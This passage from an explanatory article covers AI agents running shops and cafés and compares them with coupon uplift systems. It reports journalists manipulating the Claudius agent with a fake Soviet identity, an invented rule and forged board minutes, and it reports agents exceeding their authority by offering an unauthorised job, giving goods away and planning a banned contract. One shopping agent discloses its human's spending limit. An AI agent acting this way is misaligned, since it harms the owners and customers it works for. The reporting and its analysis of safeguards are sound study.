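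The shop expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. It is hard to tell which change was responsible, because Anthropic improved the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Anthropic writes that the business may have started to make money despite its AI chief executive.

Some employees then tried other tricks, such as buying gold bars for less than the market price. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted the claim, then announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive.

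Another employee reported seeing people take goods without paying. Based on that single unverified message, Claudius offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

### The trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test both versions of the system. The agent started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 by itself, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The columnist Joanna Stern described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished.

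The first version followed its rules while only a handful of people were using it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Over more than 140 messages, investigative reporter Katherine Long persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule he had made up and had to stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

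Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, the journalists got the newer version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused to cut prices. Long then sent it a document that described the business as a corporation whose mission included fun for the paper's employees. She added forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, which accepted the decision after some discussion, and everything was free again.

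Forging board minutes to get free goods from an ordinary shop would be fraud. In this trial, Anthropic had invited the journalists to attack the system, so the results show what determined people could do but not how many customers would try. Even a few such customers may be enough to hurt a shop open to the public, because one person's trick can benefit many others. Barry's message made everything free for the whole newsroom, whereas a shopper who abandons a cart gets one coupon.

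Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window, the text a model can process at once, had filled up. Anthropic also told Stern that this model had fewer safeguards than the models the company offers to the public.

### Agents that hire people

In 2026 Andon Labs began giving agents larger businesses to run, with human staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff.

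About five months after the shop opened, Luna had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Little of the shop's loss seems to come from people gaming it. The shop had no other customers when SFGate's reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

Petr Lebedev, the first customer at Luna's store, asked for a discount on a book because he might make a YouTube video about his visit. NBC News reported that Luna let him have a sweatshirt worth around $70, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. An NBC reporter later tried the same approach to get a candle, but Luna refused, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

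Publicity may well be worth $70 to a new shop, but the sweatshirt bought publicity only if Lebedev would not have made the video without it. A visit to an AI-run shop is a good subject for a video anyway, so he may have been the equivalent of an always-buyer. The refusal doesn't show that Luna had learned this, since the two requests differed in the person, the item and the timing.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm lost money faster. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started in mid-April with $21,000. By May 12 it had spent more than $16,000 and brought in only $5,700, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of the spending was for setting up the café, but Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said that once old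 orders drop out of the context window, the agent forgets them.

Mona was better at recruitment. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers.

Managing staff also requires an agent to enforce its own rules. Stan writes that one of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and reassess the employee, and people at the company made the final decision. According to SFGate, the employee had also left their post during shifts and charged snacks to the shop's card.

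Nothing in these accounts shows that the employee deliberately exploited Luna's poor memory, but anyone who noticed that warnings had no consequences could have done so. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees everyone's pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. This guarantee also means that Luna cannot use workers' wages to reward punctuality.

In September, Andon Labs announced that it would open the platform behind these businesses to other people. The platform gives agents access to email, phones and banking, and Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for it.

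### Agents that shop for a customer

An agent can also work for the buyer. It could fill a cart, abandon it, watch for the discount email and complete the purchase when the best offer arrives. The customer would have to do little more than wait, so more customers who would have bought without a discount would find it worthwhile to pretend to hesitate.

The table uses Munro's coupon game to show how the shop's best rule changes as agents reduce the trouble of leaving a cart.

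| Maximum trouble of leaving a cart | Best share of cart-leavers to pay | Extra profit from coupons, per customer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 75% | 70 cents |
| $5 | 37.5% | 35 cents |
| $1 | 7.5% | 7 cents |

As the trouble of gaming coupons approaches zero, the shop's profit from them does too, and the shop does best to give coupons to almost nobody. Persuadable customers then lose the discounts they used to get. But an agent can't remove all the trouble, because someone who needs a suitcase by Friday still can't wait two weeks for an offer. Delays would therefore deter some people from gaming the coupons.

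Shopping agents could also spread tricks faster than people do. A company that runs an agent for a million customers can see how long each shop took to send a coupon, then use the best timing for every customer the next day. Customers would not have to read about the trick or even know the agent was using it.

A shopping agent can reveal its customer's spending limit to a seller. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded goods on behalf of the company's employees. One agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned in the same message that its human had allowed it to buy something for under $5. A seller who wanted the highest price could have asked for $4.99. This seller was friendly, and one exchange cannot show how often agents reveal their limits.

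Customers have been slow to let agents complete purchases. Walmart began selling products directly inside ChatGPT after announcing a partnership with OpenAI in October 2025. An executive later said shoppers were a third as likely to buy those products as ones that required clicking through to Walmart's site, KrASIA reports. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, since people who click through may already be more eager to buy. ChatGPT brought Walmart new customers at about twice the rate of search engines.

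### Paying people to use Qwen

Alibaba has paid people to get used to shopping through an agent. In February 2026, before the Lunar New Year, it promised up to 3 billion yuan (about $434 million) in promotions for its AI assistant, Qwen. Users who completed a purchase through the app got coupons, including some for free drinks. They could describe what they wanted, refine the order in conversation and pay without leaving the chat.

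KrASIA reports that people ordered 10 million drinks on the first day, which briefly overwhelmed the app and led Alibaba to pause parts of the promotion. Alibaba counted more than 120 million orders in six days. Even if the whole budget went to those orders, Alibaba spent no more than 25 yuan ($3.60) on each.

The number of orders is a poor measure of uplift, because free milk tea appeals to almost everyone. Alibaba's delivery service filled the food and drink orders, and some of these customers would probably have ordered from it anyway through another Alibaba app. Some users may have changed their behavior more, since Alibaba says about 1.56 million people aged 60 or over made their first online purchase through Qwen.

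The payments were also supposed to create a habit. Qwen had fewer than 10 million daily users in early February and 30 million at its peak. The number fell after the holiday, as it did for rival assistants Doubao and Yuanbao, which had also run promotions. If the full budget bought 20 million extra daily users, each cost 150 yuan. If only one in five stayed, each lasting user cost 750 yuan, or about $108. Alibaba would need to track a holdout group for months to find out how many stayed because of the coupons.

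KrASIA suggests that Alibaba may eventually earn commissions or fees on purchases made through Qwen. Alibaba would then have less reason to have Qwen find customers the lowest price, or advise them to leave items in their cart and wait for a discount.

### How these agents compare with uplift systems

The shop agents and a well-run uplift system both give away a company's money, but with very different controls.

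| | Well-run uplift system | Shop agents in these trials |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a payment changes | Compares customers with a holdout group | Tracked sales and profit, with no holdout group for discounts |
| Enforcing the budget | A separate program limits total discounts | People checked some purchases, but the agent could set prices to zero |
| Remembering past claimants | Records each account's offers and purchases | Kept notes and later a customer database, but often lost track of its own rules |
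| How fast people learn its weaknesses | Usually over weeks or months | Within days, sometimes in one conversation |

A shop could create a holdout group by having separate software block a random tenth of the discounts an agent offers. The software would have to keep blocking discounts for the same customers, or they would ask again until they got one.

Budgets are harder to enforce because an agent can lose money without buying anything. An $80 limit on purchases does not stop it from cutting every price to zero. (A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so either a person approved that purchase or the limit did not work.) An agent can also get around a limit by promising to pay later. In Anthropic's office, Claudius and Cash were ready to agree on a price for 400 pounds of onions months in advance and pay the customer the difference if the price rose. The contract would have cost nothing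 at first, but every 10-cent rise in the price per pound would have cost the shop $40. They dropped the plan when an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

Software outside the model could reject any price below cost and limit the total value of discounts and promises each week. These limits would help only if customers could not change them by talking to the agent. Cash had its own rule against low margins, but forged minutes were enough to remove its authority. The minutes would have had no effect if a manager had to log in to another system to change the limit.

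A database can also keep a more reliable record of past claimants than a conversation can. Stripe's one-time limit on retention discounts, for example, applies no matter how persuasive a customer's second excuse is. An agent that tries to keep everything in its context window may lose track of its original instructions as conversations accumulate.

People can learn an agent's weaknesses quickly because it answers them at once, often with a reason. If a shop uses a publicly available model, anyone can also try out arguments on it privately before approaching the shop, whereas outsiders usually have no copy of a retailer's uplift model. Inconsistent answers don't offer much protection, because Munro's lottery works only if each try takes some effort, and asking an agent again takes almost none.

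The comparison with uplift systems is unfair to the agents in some ways. Uplift systems have had decades of commercial development, while these shops were small experiments, and some of their customers had been invited to break them. Most of the tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The shops also lost money through bad stock decisions and running costs, so their total losses do not measure how much they lost to gaming.

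A company can use a language model and still measure its effects properly. iFood, for example, tested its language model in a controlled trial. A shop agent could likewise work within a fixed budget and with a holdout group. It would still have to judge whether people were telling the truth, which a system that doesn't talk to people avoids.

Conversation also has advantages that the table leaves out. A customer can explain that the machine took her money and gave her nothing, and an agent can refund her even if the refund won't make her buy more, which an uplift system isn't designed to do. An agent that refused every request would be hard to exploit but would treat her badly.

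Anthropic suggests that developers could eventually reward agents for sound business decisions during training. That might make the agents less generous to people with forged documents. But an agent rewarded only for profit may also learn to steer customers against their own interests, as the selfish adversary did in the laboratory investment game.
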